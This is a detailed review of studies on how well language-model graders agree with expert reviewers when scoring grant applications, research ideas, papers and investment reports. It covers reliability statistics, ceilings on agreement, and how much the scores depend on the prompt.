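*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 70 estimates of reviewer agreement from 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The average intraclass correlation (ICC) for a single reviewer was .34, and the average kappa was .17. Larger studies found less agreement, probably because journals publish small studies mainly when agreement looks high. Giving large studies more weight lowers the average ICC to .23.

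Agreement among grant reviewers is about as low. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single reviewer ranged from .18 to .29, depending on the funder. Averaging the usual three to five reviews raised it to between .50 and .65. To reach .75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

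The best-known study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), found even less agreement. It recreated the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications, and found no agreement in either the scores or the written criticisms. The estimated ICC was zero, with a 95% interval up to .14. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reported earlier results from the same project, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .08 for individual reviewers. Discussion raised alpha to .67 within panels, but between panels it was −.05.

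NIH had funded all 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' sample, some after revision, so there were probably few weak ones for reviewers to agree about. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality and estimated an ICC of .34 for one reviewer and .61 for the average of three. When they kept only about the best two-thirds, the estimate fell to zero. That drop probably exaggerates the effect of excluding weaker applications, because they used the same scores to pick the best applications and to measure agreement. Other reviewers had selected Pier and colleagues' applications, which distorts the estimate less.

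Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, applied generalizability theory to a somewhat wider sample. They had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, half of which NIH had turned down in their original form. About 26 scientists read each proposal. The average score from three reviewers had a reliability of only .2, and reaching .5 would take 12 reviewers. The rejected half won funding after revision, however, so this sample also lacked the weakest proposals.

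*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) reports that independent reviewers of proposals to an EU research programme agreed very well, but it measures agreement by how far scores lay from each proposal's average. That distance is small whenever everyone uses a narrow part of the scale, so close scores are little help to a funder that has to choose between proposals. Of the four Norwegian funders, the one whose reviewers gave the closest scores also had the lowest ICC, because its proposals all received similar scores.

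Reviewers agree more readily on which work is weak than on which is best. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the best. Part of this gap is due to chance, since two reviewers who rarely give top scores will agree on most rejections anyway. Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they followed the 2014 papers for seven years. Review scores correlated somewhat with later citations among rejected papers, but almost not at all (.05) among accepted ones. Citations are a crude measure of quality, but these results suggest that expert scores are a better test of whether a grader can screen out weak work than of whether it can pick the best.

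### Noise or legitimate disagreement?

Hesselberg and colleagues borrow three terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. *Level noise* comes from how harsh a reviewer is in general, *pattern noise* from how the reviewer reacts to particular proposals, and *occasion noise* from the day on which the reviewer reads them. For a model grader, the equivalents are the model, item-by-model and run components. Adjusting for each Norwegian reviewer's harshness would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5%. The remaining disagreement depends mostly on the proposal and on who reads it. As with graders A and C earlier, we can't separate pattern noise from occasion noise with only a single score from each reviewer.

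Some disagreement comes from close calls. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed committee chairs the other committee's reviews of papers on which the two committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chairs called the paper borderline and saw no real conflict. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. In some cases, one committee had found an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. Averaging scores works poorly in such cases, because if one reviewer finds a fatal error and two others miss it, the average score may still be fairly high, and a grader that also finds the error will seem wrong by comparison.

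Reviewers may also disagree because they value different things. In the Norwegian data, specialists disagreed roughly 15% more than other reviewers, perhaps because they knew of more to argue about or received the harder applications. Even co-authors, who presumably understand their own work, disagreed about a third of the time over which of their joint NeurIPS papers was better. Carole Lee, who helped reanalyse the NIH data, has argued that such differences can be legitimate. Hill, in *peer review agreement*, concludes from this that reviewers should discuss their views before anyone reduces them to numbers, because early averaging discards the reasons behind the scores.

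More agreement isn't always better. Forscher and colleagues' reviewers agreed more about the quality of the investigator than about any other NIH criterion, possibly because they could count past grants and publications. They agreed much less about a proposal's significance. Reaching a reliability of .5 on significance would take 17 reviewers, even if only the ranking of proposals mattered. A funder could make its reviews more reliable by giving the investigator more weight, but it might then choose worse research.

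The average of many experts' ratings is still a useful target for testing a grader if the aim is to predict what experts as a group would think. It is less useful if the group is wrong or if the funder sides with one school of thought.

### The ceiling on agreement with experts

Suppose two experts' scores correlate at .56, which is better than in most of the studies above. Write expert $j$'s score, in units of its standard deviation, as

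$$X_j = T + E_j$$

where $T$ is the average score that all comparable experts would give, measured from the overall mean, and $E_j$ is this expert's own deviation from it. If the deviations are unrelated to $T$ and to each other, $T$ has a variance of $\rho = .56$ and each deviation has a variance of $1-\rho = .44$. Averaging $k$ experts leaves $T$ alone and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$, so the reliability of the average is

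$$R_k = \frac{\rho}{\rho + (1-\rho)/k}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula in another form. For two experts it gives .56/(.56 + .22), or .72.

Now suppose that a grader's scores correlate at $c$ with $T$. If the grader doesn't share these particular experts' deviations, its correlation with their average is

$$g_k = c\sqrt{R_k}$$

Since $c$ can't exceed 1, $g_k$ can't exceed $\sqrt{R_k}$, which here is $\sqrt{.72}$, or about .85. Even a grader whose scores perfectly matched average expert opinion would correlate only about .85 with the average of two experts, because it couldn't predict those experts' personal deviations. At NeurIPS 2021, the correlation between committees after discussion was .586, which directly estimates the reliability of one committee's average. A grader tested against a single committee therefore has a ceiling of about .77.

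With only one expert, the ceiling is $\sqrt{.56}$, or .75. A second expert reaches only .56, because the second expert has personal deviations too and the ideal grader has none. A grader can therefore agree with an expert better than another expert does without having any insight that experts as a group lack. It can even exceed the ceiling if it shares the experts' deviations, for example because their reviews were in its training data.

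### Comparing a grader with averaged experts

Suppose a grader correlates at .59 with the average of the two experts, who correlate at .56 with each other. It is tempting to conclude that the grader agrees with experts better than they agree among themselves. But the grader had an easier target, since averaging had removed some of the noise from it. The grader's typical correlation with a *single* expert is

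$$g_1 = g_k\sqrt{\frac{1+(k-1)\rho}{k}}$$

For two experts, this is .59 × √(1.56/2), or about .52, which is below .56. The correction follows algebraically if the experts' scores have the same spread, whether or not their deviations are independent.

The comparison also works in the other direction. A third expert, just as good as the first two, would correlate with their average at

$$h_k = \rho\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

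A third expert's score correlates at .63 with the average of two experts' scores, so the grader's .59 again falls short. The third expert's own score has to be left out of the average, because any score correlates with an average that includes it. In this example, each of the original two experts' scores correlates at .88 with the average of the two.

The table gives the benchmark and the ceiling for the example and for a correlation of .25, which is closer to what studies of peer review find.

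| Experts averaged | Reliability ($\rho$ = .56) | Another expert | Ceiling | Reliability ($\rho$ = .25) | Another expert | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | .56 | .56 | .75 | .25 | .25 | .50 |
| 2 | .72 | .63 | .85 | .40 | .32 | .63 |
| 3 | .79 | .67 | .89 | .50 | .35 | .71 |
| 4 | .84 | .68 | .91 | .57 | .38 | .76 |
| 10 | .93 | .72 | .96 | .77 | .44 | .88 |

A correlation of .45 with the average of three experts would thus be poor in the first case, where another expert would reach .67, but good in the second, where another expert would reach only .35. $\rho$ has to be calculated on the same set of items, because it is lower in a sample of only strong proposals and higher in a sample of only extreme cases. It should also be based on scores the experts gave before they talked to each other.

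Small tests leave the ceiling very uncertain. If the correlation of .56 came from 50 proposals, its 95% interval would run from about .33 to .73, and the ceiling for the average of two experts could be from .71 to .92.

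## How closely do model graders match experts on proposals and papers?

In published tests, agreement between model graders and experts ranges from no better than guessing to about as good as agreement between two experts. On real grant applications, and in a survey of thousands of scientists, model graders' scores correlated with experts' scores at .35 or less. In two small tests on AI-written proposals, the best graders reached .59. The tests used different kinds of experts, items and models, so the real difference may be smaller than it looks.

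### Who rated what

The largest test is *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, which drew on 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers extracted the question behind each preprint and had 26 models propose hypotheses without seeing the original ones. They sent the preprints' authors five of these hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 on novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue them. After dropping careless responses, they had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists, all of whom knew the hypotheses came from AI. Three models graded the hypotheses with the same rubric: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, an OpenAI model that searches the web before it answers.

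Two teams that build systems for generating research ideas ran smaller tests of the model graders they had used to show that their own system beat its rivals. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaScientist*, had two experts score 50 proposals from nine systems. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InsightPro*, had three experts score 72 ideas from six systems, without telling them which system produced each idea.

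In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) used reviews of ICLR submissions to build a benchmark that covers only novelty. They kept only submissions whose reviewers differed by at most one point on novelty, and had a model condense each paper into a short research idea. The grader reads the idea and the titles and abstracts of about 25 related papers, then gives a novelty score from 1 to 5 and a reason for it.

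Grant applications are harder to study because funders usually keep them confidential. Thelwall and colleagues had to run their six models in a closed environment controlled by UKRI, which limited them to small and medium-sized models that anyone can download. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) used 142 Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994, which are public under Swedish law. For finished work, eight finance experts in *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) graded 32 investment reports that AI research tools had written about listed companies.

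The table gives correlations unless it states another measure. A dash means that there is no comparable figure.

| Study | Work graded | Items | Experts | Expert with expert | Model with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* | AI-written hypotheses | 25,139 rating sets | 5,259 authors | — | .35 at most |
| Thelwall and colleagues, reviewers | UK grant applications | 2,267 | Usually 2 to 6 each | .24 | .26 with the average, .19 with one reviewer |
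| Thelwall and colleagues, panel members | Shortlisted applications from the same calls | Part of the 2,267 | Usually 2 to 6 each | .38 | .17 with the average, .14 with one member |
| Sandström and Thelwall | Swedish fellowship applications | 142 | One or two panels each | .62 (26 applications) | .22 on average, .33 for the best model |
| Liu and colleagues, *IdeaScientist* | AI-written proposals | 50 | 2 | .56 | .51 to .59 for the top three models |
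| Liu and colleagues, *InsightPro* | AI-written ideas | 72 | 3 | .57 | .43 to .59 |
| Schopf and Färber | Ideas from conference papers | 277 in the test set | About 3 each | Within one point, by selection | F1 of 17.2 out of 100 for the best model |
| Haque and colleagues | AI-written investment reports | 32 | 8, at least 2 per report | — | 31% to 80% of pairs |

### Matching one expert or the average of several

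In the UK study, the best model was Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized model from Google. Thelwall and colleagues found that its scores correlated at .19 with those of individual reviewers, while two reviewers correlated at .24 with each other. The model's correlation was lower than the reviewers' in all four funding calls, narrowly in one social science call (.17 against .19) and by more in one engineering call (.20 against .30). Its scores correlated at .26 with the average reviewer score, but that isn't comparable with the .24, which is between individual reviewers.

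Each application had three reviewers, and the model's scores correlated at .263 with their average. The previous section's correction for averaged scores converts this to .185 with a single reviewer, almost exactly the measured .186. Another human reviewer would correlate at about .34 with the average of three, so the model is clearly worse. The model also needed ten calls per application, each with a different prompt wording, to reach .26. With five calls it reached .24.

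Panel members agreed with one another much better (.38) than the model agreed with a single panel member (.14). This comparison is unfair to the model, because panel members had read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, which makes their scores more alike. They also saw only applications that reviewers had already rated well, which left smaller differences in quality for the model to detect.

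The models also read less of each proposal than the experts did. UKRI gave them only the sections on vision and approach, although the rubric also covered the team, ethics and budget. Thelwall and colleagues therefore consider their correlations conservative. In the Swedish study, however, Gemma 3 27B did worse with more text. Its scores correlated with the experts' at .33 when it saw only the title and summary, and at .24 when it saw the full proposal. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns in the text rather than meaningfully evaluating the proposals.

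The Swedish panels agreed with each other at .62, about twice as well as the best model agreed with them, but that figure comes from 26 applications and its 95% interval runs from .32 to .81. The panels' scores were also a questionable standard for judging the models. In 1997, Wennerås and Wold used the same applications to show that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get the same scores. Sandström and Thelwall removed personal information before grading, so the models' scores were unlikely to reproduce that bias. Some of the disagreement between the models and the panels may therefore come from the panels' bias rather than the models' errors.

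The graders came closer to the experts on AI-written proposals. The two experts who rated the *IdeaScientist* sample correlated at .56, and the top three graders correlated at .51 to .59 with the experts' average. Liu and colleagues call this comparable to the experts' agreement with each other. As the worked example in the previous section showed, a correlation of .59 with the average corresponds to .52 with a single expert, and a third expert would have correlated at .63 with the average. The best grader falls a little short of an expert, but with only 50 proposals the difference could easily be chance.

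*InsightPro* found a similar result. Averaged over six criteria, the three experts correlated at .57 with one another, and GPT-6 Astra correlated at .59 with the experts. If .59 is its correlation with individual experts, GPT-6 Astra agreed with them as well as they agreed with one another. If .59 is its correlation with the average of all three, its correlation with a single expert is about .50, below the experts' .57, and another expert would have reached .67 against the same average. With 72 ideas, the 95% interval around .59 runs from about .4 to .7, so the data are consistent with GPT-6 Astra either matching an expert or doing worse.

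Disagreement among experts limits how high these correlations can be. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling corrects for this and estimates how well the grader tracks the average opinion of all comparable experts. The estimate is .38 for Gemma 3 27B on UK applications, compared with .49 for a single reviewer. It is .70 for the best grader of the *IdeaScientist* proposals, compared with .75 for a single expert. Noisier reviewers therefore explain only part of the difference between the two studies.

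The survey of scientists has no such benchmark, because no second scientist rated the same hypotheses. The Deep Research model was the best grader, but no grader's correlation with the scientists' ratings exceeded .35 on any criterion. A grader at .35 would predict a scientist's ratings better than a colleague could if two scientists' ratings correlated at .25, as is common in peer review, but much worse if they correlated at .56. Either way, none of the three graders could predict an individual scientist's ratings with much accuracy.

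### Choosing the better of two

Pairs make the size of these correlations easier to grasp. For the UK applications, Thelwall and colleagues calculated Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the share in the same order is

$$\frac{1+\tau}{2}$$

For Gemma 3 27B, tau ranged from .15 to .22, depending on the call. Someone who used its scores to choose between two applications would therefore agree with the average reviewer 57% to 61% of the time.

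The survey of scientists produced similar results. The researchers turned the ratings into 5,000 pairs in which the same scientist had rated both hypotheses, so that one scientist being harsher than another would not affect the comparison. Graders that scored each hypothesis separately still did about as well as guessing. On novelty, the Deep Research model chose the scientist's favourite only 43% of the time. It probably fell below 50% because of ties, since giving both hypotheses the same score cannot match either order. Graders that compared the two hypotheses directly got 53% to 61% right, although their choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

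### Scores in the upper middle

Ties are common because graders use little of the scale. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, the scientists often rated weak hypotheses harshly, while the models rated nearly everything slightly above the middle of the scale. Telling the models to use extreme scores increased the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 on the nine-point scale. In one UK engineering funding call, Gemma 3 27B's scores had a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.82 for reviewers' scores. Gemma's scores varied less partly because each was an average of ten scores.

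A narrow range of scores harms a ranking only through rounding, since stretching the scores would leave their order unchanged. If a grader considers one proposal slightly better than another but has to give whole numbers, both may get a 4. Thelwall and colleagues explain that averaging several calls can recover some of the difference. A proposal that gets 4 four times and 5 once averages 4.2, which puts it ahead of one that gets 4 every time.

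For a funder with a pass mark, bunched scores are a bigger problem, because weak proposals may never fall below it. The novelty benchmark tests this directly by checking whether graders give the right score. Schopf and Färber measure success with F1. For each level of the scale,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where $P$ is the share of ideas the grader put at that level that belong there, and $R$ is the share of ideas belonging there that the grader found. They then average the five results and multiply by 100. GPT-5 did best of seven models, with 17.2. The test set has 15, 60, 87, 81 and 34 ideas at levels 1 to 5, and with those numbers a grader that picked levels at random would get about 18.5.

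GPT-5's scores were off by 0.93 points on average, which Schopf and Färber consider fairly small. But a grader that gave every idea a 3 would be off by only 0.86. None of the seven models identified any of the 15 ideas that were not novel at all. Llama 3.3 70B did about as well as a grader that gave every idea a 4.

These results are bad for anyone who needs correct scores, but they don't show how well the models rank ideas, because F1 penalizes a model for being consistently harsher or more lenient than the reviewers. The levels are also partly Schopf and Färber's creation. The ICLR reviewers scored technical and empirical novelty on a different scale, and the benchmark averages those scores and divides the range into five levels. A reviewer whose scores ended up at level 1 never said that the paper fit the benchmark's definition of that level, "all aspects already exist in prior work".

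According to Sandström and Thelwall, the funder La Caixa rejects a proposal without a full review only if its model scores the proposal as weak and two experts agree. This protects against scores that are too low but not against scores that are too high. A weak proposal with a high score goes on to full review, which takes reviewers' time but doesn't put a good proposal at risk.

The models in the survey also rated the AI-written hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own. DeepSeek R1 gave the AI-written hypotheses an average of 7.30 and the authors' hypotheses 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and 4.36. The scientists rated only the AI-written hypotheses, so there are no expert scores to check this preference against. Still, a grader with such a preference could make a system that generates ideas look better than the scientists it is compared with. A later section covers graders'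 bias toward AI-written papers.

### Training a grader on experts' preferences

The researchers behind the survey also trained a grader of their own. They started from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, and turned it into a *reward model*, which gives each item a number meant to reflect people's preferences. Its training used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a scientist prefers hypothesis 1 to hypothesis 2 depends on the difference between their scores $s_1$ and $s_2$:

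$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

Two hypotheses with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises the higher-scoring hypothesis's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the scientists' actual preferences more probable. The researchers also required a larger gap in scores when a scientist had rated two hypotheses far apart.

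On pairs held back from training, the version for biology chose the hypothesis the scientist preferred 69% of the time on novelty, 62% on feasibility and 67% on probability of being true. The version for social science scored 64%, 62% and 67% on the same criteria. The best general-purpose reward model scored between 49% and 55%. The text of a hypothesis therefore contains information about how a scientist will rate it that the prompted graders weren't using, so a prompted grader's low score doesn't mean that experts' judgments are unpredictable.

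*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* also reports that the trained grader beat human reviewers, who agreed on 61% of pairs of conference papers. The comparison isn't fair, because the human figure measures agreement between different reviewers, while the trained grader had to predict the choices of a single scientist who had rated both hypotheses. The two papers in a pair also usually had different reviewers, so one harsh reviewer could reverse their order. A fair test would have had a second scientist rate the same five hypotheses.

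A trained grader also learns whatever else influences the ratings. Scientists rated a hypothesis as more feasible, more probable and less novel the more it resembled their own. A grader that learned this pattern would mark down unfamiliar ideas on feasibility and probability, regardless of merit. The researchers expect that such a grader will need retraining as each field's standards change. It also has to be trained on every criterion it will be used for. Versions trained only on novelty chose correctly on feasibility just 41% to 49% of the time, while a single version trained on novelty, feasibility and probability together did as well as separate versions for each.

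### Finished papers and reports

A finished paper gives a grader results to check as well as a plan to assess. Sandström and Thelwall summarize earlier studies in which models' quality scores for published journal articles correlated weakly to moderately with experts' scores. Agreement was better in the health, life and physical sciences than in other fields. But the models had seen only titles and abstracts, which aren't enough to evaluate an article, so the correlations partly reflect how well models can guess its quality.

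The AAAI-26 trial produced AI reviews of whole papers but without scores, so Biswas and colleagues instead asked authors, reviewers and committee members how good the reviews were. Respondents generally found them useful, and preferred them to human reviews for technical accuracy and for suggestions about the research. They also reported that the AI misread some equations and tables, wrote too much, and had trouble telling important problems from minor ones.

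That last weakness matters most for scoring. Two reviewers can list the same flaws in a paper and reach opposite decisions if only one considers a particular flaw fatal. So a reader who agrees with every point in an AI review hasn't confirmed that its overall judgment is right. The review may also have influenced the reader, as the reviewers' comments may have influenced the UK panel members.

The novelty benchmark shows that a model can give much the same reasons as experts and still give poor scores. GPT-5's reasons covered about 90% of the experts' arguments about what was already known and 86% of their arguments about what was new, and it invented almost nothing. Yet its scores were no better than random. The coverage figures are somewhat high because GPT-4.1 did the matching and because GPT-5 often gave about twice as many arguments as the experts, which gave it more chances to match.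 Even so, an expert who read its reasons would probably have found them sensible, and could easily have trusted the scores as well.

Haque and colleagues found that an expert needed tens of hours to grade a single investment report, which helps to explain why they tested their graders on only 32. The reports covered eight companies, with one report per company from each of four AI tools, and the experts rated comprehensiveness, coherence, quality of assumptions and depth of analysis. GPT-5 agreed with the experts' comparisons of pairs of reports in 80% of cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 in 31%. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't match the experts on any pair of reports from Perplexity, one of the four tools. A team that had picked its grader without testing it could therefore have ended up with one that disagreed with its experts on most pairs.

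Investment reports also contain forecasts, so their grades can be compared with how accurate the forecasts were. GPT-5 gave reports by professional analysts an average of 2.84 out of 4, and those by four AI tools between 2.02 and 2.31. The analysts' forecasts of company results were also the most accurate, with an average error of 17.1%. Among the AI tools, though, higher grades didn't go with more accurate forecasts of these results. Grok's reports tied for the lowest grade but had the smallest error of the four (17.5%), while Gemini's had the highest grade and an error of 23.1%. Grok's share price targets, however, were by far the least accurate. Five sources of reports are too few for a firm conclusion, and a well-argued forecast can turn out wrong. But the experts graded only the quality of the analysis, so a grader that matches them perfectly could still be a poor guide to forecast accuracy.

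### Why the results differ

The scientists in the survey judged ideas about their own research and knew unpublished things about it, while the *IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro* experts had no such personal stake. Graders without information about a scientist can't predict that scientist's tastes. When the researchers gave the models information about the scientist's own ideas, agreement improved in most settings, although not significantly for the Deep Research model, which became less accurate on novelty. In *IdeaScientist* and *InsightPro*, the same two or three people also rated the whole sample, so differences in their harshness couldn't lower the correlations. But harshness explained very little of the disagreement in the Norwegian grant data, so it is unlikely to be the main reason agreement differed between the studies.

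The spread of quality in the sample could matter much more. Let $\sigma^2_q$ be the variance in quality between items, $\sigma^2_e$ an expert's error variance and $\sigma^2_g$ the grader's. The correlation between two experts and the correlation between the grader and one expert are then

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_e} \qquad\qquad g_1 = \frac{\sigma^2_q}{\sqrt{(\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_g)(\sigma^2_q+\sigma^2_e)}}$$

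A wider spread in proposal quality could account for nearly all of the difference between the UK study and *IdeaScientist*, even if neither the experts nor the graders were any better in *IdeaScientist*. In the UK study, the correlation was .24 between two experts and .19 between the grader and one expert. If an expert's error variance is set to 1, these figures correspond to a quality variance of 0.32 and a grader error variance of 1.91. If the applications had been twice as spread out in quality, the quality variance would have been four times as large, or about 1.27, and the correlations would have risen to .56 and .47. In *IdeaScientist*, the figures are .56 for the experts and .45 to .52 for the top three graders.

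It is unclear whether the spread was that wide. Proposals from nine different systems may well vary more than applications from established researchers. But the *InsightPro* sample came from the team's own two workflows and the four highest-scoring rival systems, which should have narrowed the spread, and the experts there still agreed at .57.

The graders also differ in size and age across studies. The grant studies used models small enough for a funder to run on its own machines, and the three graders in the survey date from 2025. *InsightPro* gives the clearest evidence that newer and stronger models do better, because all five of its graders scored the same ideas and were compared with the same experts. Agreement rose from .43 for Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, to .59 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6 Astra had also written all 72 ideas, but a general bias toward its own work would have raised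 every score and left the correlation unchanged. The UK study found a similar trend within the Gemma 3 family, where the smallest model did worst and the largest did best. Since the strongest graders were tested on AI-written ideas and the weaker ones on real applications, we can't tell how much of the gap between those studies is due to the models.

Results for novelty depend heavily on the statistic. GPT-5 did no better than random guessing on the ICLR benchmark, while GPT-6 Astra agreed with the *InsightPro* experts on novelty about as well as they agreed with one another. GPT-6 Astra is a newer model, but its test was also easier because it used a correlation, which doesn't penalize a grader for avoiding the ends of the scale. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (Shen, Druckmann and Zou, 2026) reports that its grader's novelty scores matched human scores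 about as well as people matched each other. Human agreement on novelty is limited too, with a kappa of .445 when people in that study chose the more novel of two solutions to a research problem.

Soundness was the hardest criterion in the *InsightPro* test for both the experts and every grader, and the only one on which GPT-6 Astra agreed with the experts less than they agreed with each other. A second experiment, in which Liu and colleagues had each idea written up as a short card and then as a detailed plan with the same core idea, suggests why. For their main system, the average soundness score from two graders rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while the score for importance fell slightly. The longer version may deserve some of that increase because it spells out more of the argument. But the idea was no better, so a funder comparing the soundness of a short proposal and a long one would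 partly be comparing how much the applicants had written.

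## How much do scores depend on the prompt and the rubric?

A change to the prompt can reverse a model grader's verdict on more than half of the items. Such a reversal is an error if the two prompts mean the same thing, but not necessarily if they define quality differently. A clearer or more detailed rubric can make scores more consistent without bringing them any closer to experts' judgments.

### Rewording, context and definition

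A *paraphrase* rewords the prompt without changing its request or information, as when "You are an impartial judge" becomes "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". *Added context* gives the grader more information, such as related papers or the fact that a conference has reviewed the work. A *changed definition* alters which work deserves a high score, for instance by dropping a warning against trivial combinations of known methods.

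In a G-study, score differences between paraphrases of the same prompt count as error, while changing a definition changes the rubric. Whether the effect of added context counts as error depends on the case. A funder that always supplies related papers can treat them as fixed, but one that could just as well have left them out should count their effect as error.

Researchers disagree about whether reordering parts of a grading prompt is a trivial edit. Kishore treats changing the order of the score levels as only a change in wording. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* counts only typos, line breaks and synonyms as trivial edits, and calls a prompt with reordered criteria a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability test. Testing again is sensible, since models can respond strongly to such changes. But a person would take both orders to mean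 the same thing, so a proposal's score is still partly arbitrary if it depends on the order.

There is little evidence on how pure paraphrasing affects scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested the two openings quoted above on ten general questions with two small OpenAI models, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. However, the second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so the change was not purely a paraphrase. *PRISM* (2026), which uses models to grade peer reviews, tested paraphrasing and removing examples separately. On its most prompt-dependent measure, paraphrasing reversed the order of only one of 15 pairs of reviewer types, and the original prompts had not clearly separated that pair. Removing the examples that anchor the scale raised every type's score. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) found that solutions to research-level mathematics problems ranked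 in nearly the same order under three grading prompts.

### An experiment on novelty

Sternlicht and colleagues tested larger changes on research ideas. To get labels, they had Claude Opus 4.6 search the reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions for passages that affirmed or disputed the contribution's originality. General praise and complaints about missing experiments didn't count. A human annotator agreed with the model's reading of 47 of 50 passages.

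A submission counted as novel if most of its reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and it was accepted with ratings in the top tenth of its field. Submissions in the less novel group met the opposite conditions. This left 154 novel and 145 less novel ideas. The graders, three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, saw each idea as an abstract without results. The models' training data ended before the submission deadline, so they couldn't have memorized the reviews.

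Graders in ideation systems mostly judge AI-written ideas, so the researchers built a second set. For each novel submission, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a novel idea in the same field and assumed that the submission was the more novel of the two. A computer science professor checked 30 of these pairs, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong, without knowing which idea came from the AI. The professor preferred the human idea every time. One person's view of 30 pairs can't confirm every label, but the test of stability doesn't need labels, because if two prompts lead to opposite verdicts on the same pair, at least one verdict is wrong.

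The reference prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting trivial combinations, unstated possibilities or new methods merely for being methods. The table shows how often each model chose the human idea over the AI-written one under this prompt and five alternatives, counting ties as wrong.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
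| Reference | 78% | 76% | 63% | 86% | 63% | 40% |
| Reference without the warnings | 68% | 64% | 53% | 81% | 48% | 18% |
| Reference without definition or warnings | 80% | 75% | 58% | 82% | 57% | 23% |
| Reviewers judged one idea novel and the other not: which is it? | 94% | 82% | 79% | 100% | 92% | 60% |
| Which idea is novel? | 41% | 76% | 56% | 73% | 58% | 36% |
| Reviewers judged one idea more novel: which is it? | 60% | 59% | 51% | 79% | 60% | 33% |

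GPT-5.4's accuracy changed the most. It was right 94% of the time when the prompt said that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. Without that information, it was right 41% of the time and chose the AI-written idea more often than the human one. Its verdicts under the two prompts differed on 55.8% of the pairs. No other model's accuracy changed by more than 34 points, and GPT-5.2's changed by only 6.

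Telling the models that reviewers had found only one idea novel helped all of them on these mixed pairs, compared with the reference prompt, but it changed accuracy by at most 4 points when people had written both ideas. A prompt that made the models better judges of novelty in general should have helped there too. The mention of reviewers may instead have given the models a hint that the novel idea was a real conference submission, as only one idea in each mixed pair was. The effect remained when Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas in a common format to remove differences in style, but the human ideas might still have stood out by being more specific. The 94% may therefore overstate how well GPT-5.4 can recognize novelty.

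The sentence did matter on pairs of human ideas when the other prompt asked only which idea is novel. Without the sentence, GPT-5.4 dropped 7 points, while Opus 4.6 dropped 21. A team that tested both graders on human papers would have chosen GPT-5.4 as the steadier one, but it failed on AI-written ideas.

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. When the models judged human ideas one at a time, removing the warnings raised GPT-5.4's F1, averaged over novel and less novel ideas, from 67 to 77 out of 100, but lowered Opus 4.6's from 81 to 74. Removing the warnings changed the definition, so some verdicts should have changed, but a better or worse definition should have moved both models' scores in the same direction.

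Because none of the five alternatives is a pure paraphrase, the experiment can't isolate the effect of synonyms or sentence order on novelty scores. It measures the effect of choices that developers of ideation systems routinely make but seldom report testing.

### Retrieval, reasoning and rival systems

Adding five abstracts of related papers, which should make novelty easier to judge, helped only some models. On the mixed pairs, it raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 by 16 points and Sonnet 4.5 by 12, but didn't help the other four. Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which the abstracts turned a correct verdict by GPT-5.4 into a wrong one. With novel ideas, the model sometimes matched each component to a different paper and dismissed the combination as obvious. With AI-written ideas, it found no single paper that covered everything and concluded that the idea was new. The prompt also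 redefined novelty as originality relative to the supplied papers, which probably encouraged both mistakes.

Even with unlimited web searches and a large reasoning budget, the newer GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11 points below Opus 4.6, which was given only five abstracts per idea. Reducing the six models' reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference to their scores. It lowered them by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them. Two purpose-built novelty evaluators scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest simple prompt.

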